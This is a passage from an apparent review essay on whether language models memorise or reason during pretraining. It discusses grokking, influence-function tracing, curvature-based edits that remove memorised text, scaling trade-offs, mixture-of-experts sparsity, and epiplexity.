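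They also examined how text moves through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each token through a few of them. While the model was memorising, different passages took increasingly different routes through these subnetworks. Later the routes became more alike, even though the loss on those passages had stopped falling. The similarity of routes had absolute correlations above 0.92 with test scores, while held-out loss had no consistent relationship with those scores.

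In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary generalisation. Models obviously learn to generalise during training, and they plausibly need something to generalise from, so any successful training run would look like this. Goedecke thinks that when Branwen and others say language models don't grok, they mean that a further large leap is still to come. Branwen's proposal to train for grokking aims at that leap.

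The study's definitions support the objection. A passage can count as memorised before the model has trained on it, if the model can already predict it well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. In Power and colleagues' experiment, the network at first failed on unseen divisions of the kind it had trained on. OLMoE could already predict new text of the kind it had trained on, and later succeeded at a different task, answering test questions.

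The sudden leaps are also partly a result of the method. The group sorted questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so each set's score had to rise sharply there. And over ten checkpoints or fewer, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly. The changes in routing are better evidence. They suggest that the model kept reorganising how it handled passages after its loss on them had levelled off, but this needn't have been a switch from memory to rules.

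Grammar allows a closer comparison with the original experiment. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, with only one sentence in each pair acceptable. They identified the shortest phrase containing each contrast and tracked the model's exposure to such phrases, which gave them a substitute for the usual division into training and test examples. Generalisation was delayed for all five grammatical phenomena they studied. After the delay, the model's internal representations of the grammatical concepts became better at predicting which sentences were acceptable. This is stronger evidence that something like grokking can happen in pretraining, though for grammar rather than reasoning.

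### From small models to large ones

Larger models memorise faster at both scales. In modular arithmetic, memorisation time fell steeply as models grew, and the larger OLMo gained more from each mention of a fictional fact. Enlarging a model without adding training text should therefore favour memorising. Developers usually add text as well, which shifts the balance back towards shared patterns.

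Repetition also favours memorising specific text in both studies. Wang and colleagues' larger models came to favour the exact strings that recurred often in training, and OLMo's probability for a passage's exact wording rose most when the passage was repeated unchanged. In a single pass through varied text, most of what repeats is shared across documents, such as grammar, common facts and procedures.

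Delays also occur at both scales, but the extreme delay in modular division lasted 110,000 passes over a few thousand examples. Pretraining makes far fewer passes over most of its text.

Branwen expected models to rely on memorised solutions at first and general ones later. For patterns that run through most of the text, models often rely on the general solution from the start, which supports his case because a model doesn't have to exhaust its capacity to memorise before it generalises. For a narrow kind of problem that recurs in a few familiar forms, a large model may well memorise the answers first. Once it predicts them correctly, those examples do little to teach it the rule, and it may finish pretraining without learning it.

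## What do trained models draw on when they answer?

Researchers can trace a trained model's answer back to the training documents that made it more likely. This work suggests that models solve simple mathematical problems with procedures learned from many documents. Researchers can also remove part of the network and see which abilities suffer, and these experiments suggest that models' arithmetic depends on the same kind of parameters as their stored facts.

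### Tracing an answer to its documents

To find out whether a document contributed to an answer, researchers could train the model again without that document and see whether the answer became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so they estimate the effect with influence functions:

influence ≈ (gradient of the answer) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the document)

The document's gradient is the direction in which training on it pushes the parameters, and the answer's gradient is the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two directions are roughly the same, training on the document made the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, records how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. The formula includes H because a single document can move the parameters a long way in directions that barely affect the loss on the rest of the corpus, but hardly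 at all in directions that would sharply raise the loss on many other documents. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and found the slope of the line through two points. The larger one found slopes and solved linear equations. Both models solved the mathematical problems step by step, and the influence scores cover the whole written solution.

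The group first checked the method on a smaller task, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and retrained the model, its accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they removed 2,000 at random.

Each question produces a list of 5 million scores, and the correlation between two lists shows how much the model draws on the same passages to answer both questions. The average correlation for pairs of factual questions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger, compared with 0.32 for pairs of slope questions in the smaller model.

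Slope questions also look alike, so Ruis and colleagues added control questions that resemble them but need no calculation. One states that a line's slope is −22 and then asks for the slope. Its average correlation with the real slope questions was 0.05. For each mathematical task, they then found the highest correlation between any of the task's questions and a question of another kind. They counted how many of the 190 pairs of questions within the task had a higher correlation than that.

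| Task | Model | Pairs above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 |
| Two-step sums | 7 billion | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarity explains most of the correlation for linear equations and contributes to it for the other problem types. The correlation was 0.89 between two slope solutions with the same layout but different numbers, and 0.55 between two with the same answer but different line breaks.

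For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential passages. The group searched the 500 most influential passages for each question, or one in every 10,000. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, which was given more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. When the smaller model gave the height of Mount Everest, the most influential passage was a trivia quiz that asked for the highest mountain.

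The sample contained the answers to many of the sums, but they had little influence. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found at least one step, such as 5 + 4 = 9, in a passage that ranked outside the top 500 for influence. A page of exercises on the order of operations ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20. For slopes and linear equations, their search of the sample found only three steps. There may have been little for a model to look up, so the missing answers are weaker evidence for these questions.

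For the slope questions, many of the influential passages explained how to calculate a slope. The top 100 passages included at least one that gave the method as a formula or code for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One such passage was a short JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line through two points.

Code was prominent among the influential passages for all the mathematical tasks. For the smaller model, text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, was 50 times as common among the 50 most influential passages as in the training data. For the larger model, it was 62 times as common. But code was also heavily over-represented among the passages that made the solutions *less* likely, and among those that influenced the control questions. Code clearly affects how these models write out a solution,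 but the rankings don't show that more of it would make them reason better.

For the same amount of information in the answer, individual passages usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. This is consistent with models learning a fact from a few documents but a method from many. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked passages accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, which does not fit that explanation. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the result could also be noise.

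### How far to trust the tracing

Ruis and colleagues chose easy tasks that avoided fractions and that the models got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They also scored only a sample of the corpus, so the models could in principle have drawn their solutions from rare documents that the sample missed. The group thinks this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, especially since the passages that ranked highly were so relevant. The study also left out both models' later training in following instructions, which may explain some of the shared step-by-step layout.

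A more recent test weakens the evidence from the missing answers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained some small models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to particular facts or grammatical constructions. For cases that only the full-corpus models got right, they checked whether influence functions would identify the removed sentences.

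On average, those sentences scored higher than the rest. But among the ten most influential sentences for a fact in a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and another 66 per cent mentioned just one. The results for grammar were mixed. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the same construction, while for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" the figure was at most 30 per cent.

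Influence functions therefore tend to find relevant text but can miss the text that states the answer. The model may still have learned from a sum that is missing from the top 500. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more reliable, because the same weakness should affect both. The correlations between slope questions don't depend on finding the answer.

### Separating the weights

Merullo and colleagues analyse the network instead of the documents. The loss is flat in a given direction if a small change to the model's parameters in that direction hardly affects it, and has high curvature if the same change makes it rise steeply.

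For a single memorised passage, the curvature can be very high, because a small nudge to the parameters may destroy the exact wording. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article from Goodfire, where the group works, explains why the curvature is low when averaged over many texts. If a nudge adds 5 bits of loss on one memorised passage in 1,000 and none on the rest, the average loss rises by only 0.005 bits. A nudge that adds 0.1 bits on every passage raises the average by 0.1 bits. Average curvature is therefore low for parameters that few texts depend on and high for those that many texts share.

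The group applied this to the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which process each position separately after attention has gathered information from earlier ones. Each layer contains several large matrices of weights. A technique called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it possible to estimate the curvature of a matrix and edit it accordingly:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model, and record the activations, which are the numbers entering the matrix, and the gradients of the loss at its output.
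2. Summarise the activations in a table A and the gradients in a table G. A shows which input patterns are strong, and G shows which changes in the output affect the loss most.
3. Find the main patterns in each table (its eigenvectors) and their strengths (its eigenvalues). Pair every input pattern v with every output pattern u. Each pair defines one component of the matrix, which responds to v by producing u.
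4. Estimate the curvature of each component by multiplying the two strengths.
5. Rewrite the matrix as a weighted sum of these components. Keep those with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if two output patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and two input patterns have strengths 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, so keeping 60 per cent of the curvature means keeping only the first component. A small minority of components may also hold most of the curvature in a real matrix.

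The researchers identified memorised text by looking for training passages that the model could continue word for word. They then compared how strongly different input patterns in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 responded to memorised and ordinary text. At one layer, the half with the lowest curvature responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to ordinary text. The separation is only partial, since both kinds of pattern respond to both kinds of text.

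Merullo and colleagues then edited three of the model's 32 layers. In each layer, they kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two matrices. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | What it requires | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the training corpus | Recitation | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Historical quotations | Recitation | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| PopQA | Facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| TriviaQA | Facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
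| GSM8K | School word problems with arithmetic | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source page supplied | Finding facts in a text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| BoolQ | Answering yes or no about a text | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | Logic | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | Logic | 32.8 | 30.4 |

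Recitation nearly disappeared, recall of facts fell by between a sixth and a quarter, and performance on logic hardly changed. Recall of the rarest facts fell most. Accuracy at naming the person who runs a company fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. These results fit the idea that a component's curvature reflects how much text relies on it.

The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary held-out text from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of about 0.26 bits per token, so the discarded components did more than reproduce memorised passages.

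The logic results also need some caution. Guessing gets half of the Boolean expressions right, since the answer is always true or false. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the improvement with the edited model's working for "False or not (True) and False". The model groups the terms wrongly and evaluates one part wrongly, but still reaches the correct answer because its last step joins that part to "False" with "and", which gives "False" whatever that part's value. The edit evidently preserved the model's performance on these puzzles, but that performance may never have involved much sound reasoning.

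### Why does arithmetic fall with the facts?

Performance on addition fell at least as far as factual recall, while logic survived. This is surprising because addition is the standard example of a rule that takes less space to store than a list of answers. The damage was narrow. In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly and worked out the 80 and the 160 correctly, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects also fell, from 62 to 40 per cent, while its score on computer science questions did not change.

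Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many sums, which a model of this size has ample room to do, or it may calculate with precise components that little other text uses. Curvature cannot distinguish the two, because it measures how much the average text depends on a component, not what the component does. If calculations appear once in 10,000 tokens, an addition routine could look almost as flat as a memorised quotation.

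Goodfire compares the model to people who rely on memorised multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. Other researchers have found language models that add using narrow rules of thumb, some of which apply only to particular ranges of numbers, or trigonometric patterns, which amount to a more general method. It would help to know whether common sums survive the edit better than rare ones, as common facts do. If they do, that would suggest the model stores them separately.

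Both explanations fit the finding that mathematical answers rest on shared procedures. A written solution contains a method and some calculations. For a slope, the method is to divide the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position, and the calculations are steps like 25 − 47 = −22. Ruis and colleagues scored whole solutions, which are mostly method and layout, and noticed that the specific numbers hardly affected the correlations.

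Part of the reason may be that a token the model already predicts with near certainty contributes very little to the gradient. A model that usually gets its arithmetic right may predict the digits after an equals sign more confidently than the wording of its next sentence. If so, influence scores mostly reflect the wording and the choice of method, while the edit mostly damaged the calculations. A model could have learned the method from hundreds of documents and still work out 25 − 47 with a collection of narrow components.

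The model may also have memorised the sums even though passages containing them rank low in influence. Influence functions estimate the effect of a single document, and 7 − 4 = 3 may appear in so many documents that removing any one of them would change nothing.

This reconciliation is a conjecture, since the two groups studied different models and neither measured what attention contributes. Ruis and colleagues treated attention as fixed, and Merullo and colleagues edited only feed-forward layers. Ruis and colleagues suggest that attention may handle the numbers in a solution. If so, neither study examined that part of the procedure.

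### Does performance follow the training text?

If a model recalls an answer from its training data, its confidence should depend on how often the data paired that answer with the question. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training corpus is public. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in the correct answer, counted how often both appeared in the same document, and estimated a probability from the counts:

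estimated probability = count of both phrases together / count of the question phrase

They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's own probabilities. This correlation is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

On TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 in the larger models and rose with model size. On the more specialised knowledge questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. It was generally weaker for the MMLU questions that need reasoning. There was no significant correlation for translation or for the word problems in GSM8K. When translating, larger models produced more pairs of phrases that never occur together in the corpus.

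As these models grew, their trivia answers followed the training text more closely, while their translations followed it less. Scale seems to have improved both recall, on trivia, and a more general skill, on translation.

The result for mathematics is weaker evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that accuracy near chance limits what any tracing method can show, since tracing can't show how a model solves problems it gets wrong. Counting phrases also misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models further on problems equivalent to test items but worded differently. Scores rose on other items from the same test but not on related tests. Although this training came after pretraining, it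 shows that a model can benefit from near-copies that a search for matching phrases would miss.

Accuracy is harder to interpret than the probabilities. In the larger Pythia models, it generally rose with the number of matching phrases on all four tasks, including translation, but matching text gives a model both more answers to memorise and more examples from which to learn a skill. A 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues is more suggestive. They found that a model's accuracy on numerical problems correlated strongly with how often their terms appeared in its training data, as *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) recounts. A complete rule for addition would work as well on rare numbers as on common ones, so this result suggests that the model memorised sums, learned narrow rules of thumb, or applied a rule unreliably.

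Some questions require both facts and a rule. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two countries has the larger area. To answer properly, a model has to recall both areas and compare them. It could also take a shortcut, such as choosing the country its training text mentions more often, or always choosing the one named first in the question. The frequency shortcut works moderately well, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

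The group tested which of these best predicted the choices of four OLMo-2 models at successive stages of pretraining. All four relied on frequency at the earliest stage and then on the order of the names. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did not move beyond these two cues. The 13-billion-parameter model began to choose according to the real areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so after about 400 billion tokens.

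Chan and colleagues also trained models with 163 million parameters to test the effect of varying the training text. Trained on 1.1 billion tokens, these models learned to compare areas only if correct comparisons made up at least 0.1 per cent of the text. At 0.01 per cent, they kept choosing by position. When all countries appeared about equally often, the models relied less on the shortcut of choosing the more frequently mentioned country, and they learned to compare areas sooner. With a natural mix of common and rare names, models that had learned to compare were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

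OLMo-2 7B, the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, scored 78 per cent on trivia questions before the edit. But when asked which of two countries was larger, it chose mainly by the order in which the question named them. It did this from soon after pretraining began until the end of the main stage.

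## Do knowledge and reasoning improve together as loss falls?

As models grow and train on more text, they usually get better at both recalling facts and solving problems, but at different rates. This is because how much a model knows depends mainly on how many parameters it has, while how well it does mathematics and writes code depends more on how much text it has trained on and how much computation it does for each token. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in what they know or in how well they reason.

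### More parameters or more text

Training a model with p parameters on t tokens takes about 6 × p × t arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance for knowledge and for reasoning separately. At each of nine budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest, they trained models of different sizes and worked out which size gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to each test.

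The knowledge tests included trivia and exam questions. The group used code as a stand-in for reasoning so that it didn't have to define the term. Its baseline was the model sizes that Meta's developers had calculated would give the lowest loss on general text. The best size for knowledge was generally larger than the baseline, especially at small compute budgets, and the best size for code was smaller. The group found the same pattern in tests it had set aside until it had formed its hypothesis.

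The training data could have caused this difference. About 58 per cent of it was rich in facts and only 20 per cent was code, so a model might have needed longer training just to cover enough code. To test this, the group varied the share of code from 11 to more than 80 per cent, and the share of knowledge from 22 to 85 per cent, at the smallest budget. The best model size for each skill grew with that skill's share of the data, so the mixture explained part of the gap. But at equal shares, the best size for knowledge was still larger than the best size for code. The two sizes matched only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge.

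Roberts and colleagues suggest that knowledge is harder to compress than code. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which every new fact takes more storage while a rule can serve any number of programs. However, code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning. Much of it is routine, and the group measured loss on reference answers rather than whether the models could write working programs.

Cai, Cui and colleagues found a similar split in the public test scores of 285 models from 170 families (*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, 2025). Their statistical model gives each family its own starting level in four skills and estimates how much each skill improves with the logarithms of parameter count and training token count. The four skills have different scales, so the numbers below are best compared within a row.

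| Skill | Test that defines it | Effect of parameters | Effect of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | BBH | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Mathematics depends more on training tokens, and common sense more on parameters. Logic puzzles don't fit the pattern, since they require reasoning but seem to benefit more from parameters. However, the uncertainty for logic puzzles is large enough that the difference could easily be chance.

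Cai and colleagues also calculate how a developer should divide a budget of about 6 × 10²² operations between model size and training tokens. They get 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, and 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. These sizes shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula puts as much of the budget as it can into whichever resource has the larger effect, and stops only at limits that the researchers set to stay within the range of existing models. The formula may also overstate the effect of training tokens, because developers who train on more text may also choose better text or include more mathematics.

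### More storage without more computation

Adding parameters to an ordinary, or dense, model increases both its storage and the computation it does for each token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as OLMoE, allow researchers to vary the two separately. Each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks, or experts, so adding more experts increases the total number of parameters but keeps the number used for each token about the same.

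Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, tested which tasks benefit from adding experts to a model. They had models memorise phone books of random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total number of parameters, even when few of them were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. They also trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points, and tested them on new networks. Adding experts helped little on this task, but making the whole model wider improved results.

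The group proved a version of this result for models with a single layer. Attention first compresses information about the network into one vector, and the chosen expert receives only that vector. If the vector is too narrow to record which points are connected, no expert can recover the missing information, however many the model has. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers, such as the 12-layer models used in the experiment.

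Models trained on about 65 billion tokens of real text behaved similarly. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about the world, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. The larger mixture-of-experts models also did noticeably better on mathematical problems from their training data than on new ones, even though they had seen each training problem only once.

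Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that extra experts can make reasoning worse. They trained models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of it mathematics, with 8 to 256 experts in each layer. As they added experts, training loss, held-out loss and the loss on trivia answers all kept falling. On school word problems, accuracy and the loss on the written solutions both improved up to a point and then got worse.

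Performance on the word problems peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Reinforcement learning on similar problems after pretraining raised the scores, as did taking the most common of 128 answers, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. A separate set of models trained mostly on Python code showed a similar decline on programming tests when many parameters were active.

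Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the extra experts get too little text to learn from. If a layer sends each token through 2 of its 8 experts, each expert processes an average of 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 256 experts, the average falls to about 1 billion. Only one expert needs to store a particular phone number, but several may have to learn the same procedure, each from a small part of the text. If this explanation is right, more text should help, and the group expects the best number of experts to rise with a larger corpus.

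The two studies disagree about whether models with equal loss reason equally well. Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models knew more than dense models with the same perplexity but reasoned about equally well. Nakamura's group found that, at the same training loss, models that sent each token through more experts were better at mathematics. The earlier study always used two experts per token, usually out of 64 or fewer, so it may have missed the effect. In both studies, though, loss could fall because a model stored more, with little or no benefit to its reasoning, as Ruthenis expected. However, the models were small and the amount of text was fixed.

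### How large a model needs to be to combine facts

A model may answer some questions on a reasoning test from memory. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing small models on facts they could only have inferred. The training data consisted of statements such as (A, father of, B), with random numbers in place of the names. If A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers left some of these implied facts out of the training data, then asked the models about them, giving ten options for each answer. The models never saw the rules and couldn't write out intermediate steps.

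Larger models always had lower training loss. After long training, however, models of intermediate size had the lowest loss on the missing facts. Earlier checkpoints of the larger models could do as well, but with further training the larger models overfitted. One of the datasets contained 310,000 real facts, and 10,000 training steps would take a model through all of them about 33 times. Pretraining repeats most web text far less, so large language models may not overfit in the same way.

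The smallest size that was good enough depended on how complicated the web of facts was. The group measured this by imagining a random walk from one entity to another:

graph search entropy = number of entities × (log λ + relation entropy)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. Its logarithm measures uncertainty about the next entity in the walk, and the relation entropy measures uncertainty about the type of link. Each additional bit of graph search entropy required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter.

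That is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts, but Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier figure measures the information in the facts, while theirs measures the uncertainty in moving between them. Their tests with different webs of facts are easier to interpret. Adding entities or types of relation increased the size a model needed, while adding rules had little effect, so most of the parameters may have gone into representing the facts rather than the rules. On this evidence, a model has to be large enough to hold the facts it reasons about, but increasing its size beyond that doesn't improve its reasoning.

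### Is loss a good guide to reasoning?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as loss, in bits per character, fell. This held for knowledge and common sense, code, and mathematics when they measured loss on text of a similar kind. If lower loss came almost entirely from trivia, mathematics scores probably wouldn't follow it so closely.

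But better public models tend to have more parameters and more training text, selected more carefully. These differences could both lower loss and improve reasoning, so the two could be correlated even if lower loss doesn't itself improve reasoning. When Nakamura's group changed only the number of experts, the relationship between loss and reasoning no longer held for mathematics.

Predictions for individual tests are also less reliable than predictions for averages across tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published results and found that task performance improved predictably with scale in only 39 per cent of cases. Changing only the text used to measure loss could reverse the apparent trend.

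Roberts and colleagues measured the loss of the same models on general web pages, educational web pages and code. As the share of code in the training data rose relative to knowledge, loss went up on both kinds of web page and down on code, so whether the models seemed to be improving depended on the text used to measure them. The choice of text also affected which model size seemed best. For some training mixtures, the best size measured on web pages was nearly 50 per cent larger than the best size measured on code. With the group's usual mixture, the best size differed between collections by more than 30 per cent at the smallest compute budget and still by more than 10 per cent at the three largest.

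When models are compared with people, better next-token prediction does not always come with better performance on other tasks. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people guessed the next token correctly and, in a separate test, their perplexity. People did worse on both than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, yet Ada was far worse than people at answering questions or writing programs.

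This casts doubt on Branwen's estimate that models in 2020 were still more than 0.4 bits per character short of human level, a gap he expected them to close by learning to reason. If people are this bad at predicting text, small models had passed human level without reasoning nearly as well as people do. His claim about perfect prediction could still be true, but models don't reach human-level reasoning when they reach human-level loss.

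A model can have a lower loss than a human reader and still reason less well. Suppose a model has learned the frequencies of words and phrases so precisely that its loss is 0.2 bits lower than the reader's on each of 99 tokens. The hundredth token names the murderer in a detective story, and the reader, who has followed the clues, has a loss 10 bits lower than the model's. The model's total loss over the passage is still 9.8 bits lower. People also get almost no practice at assigning probabilities to tokens, which is all that models do in pretraining.

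Average loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict. If nine-tenths of a corpus were nursery rhymes and the rest ordinary text, a model trained on it might have a loss of 0.1 bits per token on the rhymes and 3 bits on the ordinary text. Its average loss would be 0.39 bits, far below that of a much better model trained and tested only on ordinary text. If better reasoning then cut its loss on the ordinary text by 0.1 bits per token, its average would fall by only 0.01 bits.

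Scoring both models on the same text solves the nursery rhyme problem, but the text also has to be relevant. In Nakamura's experiments, average held-out loss kept falling as the models got worse at word problems, while the loss on the solutions to those problems rose. Anyone using loss to judge reasoning should therefore measure it on text where predicting the next token requires that reasoning. Even then, loss may fall because the model has become better at predicting wording or layout, so measuring loss can't replace testing whether the model gets new problems right.

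### What a model learns on the way down

Loss measures how poorly a model still predicts its data after training, not how much it had to learn. A model trained on a single nursery rhyme ends up with almost no loss, and one trained on random phone numbers that never recur ends up with a high loss, but neither has learned much. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what a model can learn from data, called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

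Like Pan and colleagues' account of compression, the definition treats a program as part of a compressed file. The program used is the one that makes the whole file shortest on average, among those that can run within a given time limit. Its length in bits is the epiplexity of the data, which represents the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The rest of the file is the time-bounded entropy, which still looks random to that learner.

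The time limit makes a large difference. For example, a short program can turn a secret starting number into a long stream of digits that looks random. A learner with unlimited computing power could try every starting number until one reproduced the digits seen so far, then predict the rest perfectly. A learner with realistic limits can't do this, so for that learner the stream has almost no epiplexity and is nearly all entropy.

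Nobody can search through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from their loss curves:

epiplexity ≈ sum over training tokens of (loss when the model first sees the token − loss of the final model on it)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The table below uses invented numbers for three datasets of 4 million tokens each.

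| Data | Average loss in each successive million tokens (bits) | Final loss (bits) | Estimated epiplexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 |
| One rhyme repeated | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Varied prose | 6, 5, 4.5, 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 million |

The prose has a much higher final loss than the rhyme, but the model has learned 33 times as much from the prose. This method is approximate. A more rigorous method, usually two to ten times slower, is to train a second model on text generated by the first and add up the differences between their predictions. The quicker method tends to give estimates several times higher, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

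A chess experiment shows that data can be harder to predict and still teach a model more. The researchers wrote out each online game in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final position. A model given the moves first can follow them to work out the position, but a model given the position first has to infer how the players might have reached it. A learner with unlimited computing power would have the same total loss in either order. With enough training, the real models had a higher loss when the position came first, but also a higher estimated epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a model learns from the data.

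The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on two new tasks. Both kinds did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. The models that had seen the position first were significantly more accurate at judging which player was ahead and by how much, despite their higher loss in pretraining. The researchers think the harder order forced these models to represent the board in more detail.

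The models trained with the position first may have transferred better partly because the new tasks were more familiar. Both tasks start from a position, and training had always required these models to use one to predict what followed. The other models were given a position only at the end of a game, so their training never required this. Still, the experiment is a clear case of a model with worse loss transferring better to a new task.

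Finzi and colleagues also give some support to the idea that prediction can force a model to reason, even making inferences that the writer of the text did not have to make. They quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery. A model that predicts the murderer's name must have worked it out from the evidence, whereas the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the clues.

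To test this, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from tables that gave the probability of each symbol following each of the others. They showed a model part of the table and asked it to predict the sequence. The program that generated the sequence only had to look up probabilities, but the model also had to infer the missing ones from the symbols so far. It first learned to use the part of the table it could see, then to estimate the rest, and its final loss matched the theoretical minimum. In a harder puzzle with hidden information, the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. So a model may learn to make an inference because that lowers its loss, but only if it has enough computing power to learn it.

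High epiplexity may also help explain why pretraining on text is so useful. The group compared equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, and found the most epiplexity in the text and the least in the images, where more than 99 per cent of the information was random. Another comparison involved two language models, one trained with ordinary sampling and the other with a method that favours data on which loss is falling quickly. The second model had higher estimated epiplexity and did better overall on seven tests.

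But a model can learn a lot without learning to reason. Epiplexity counts facts as well as rules, and the group warns that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. If a corpus repeats a directory of a million random eight-digit phone numbers often enough to make them worth storing, the directory adds about 27 million bits of epiplexity. Learning it would not make a model better at following the clues in a murder mystery.

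## Would models reason better if they memorised less?

Models trained to store far fewer facts than usual tend to make better use of text supplied with a question. But nobody has clearly shown that storing fewer facts makes a model better at solving new problems. The best evidence of improved reasoning comes from models that store at least as much as before but keep some of it in a separate memory.

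If storing facts uses capacity or training that could go towards reasoning, a model that doesn't have to store them should reason better. In experiments, such a model may recall fewer facts from its own parameters, and it may get better at using text it is given. But the claim that facts crowd out reasoning also requires the model to get better at solving problems it has never seen.

### Two proposals for models that know less

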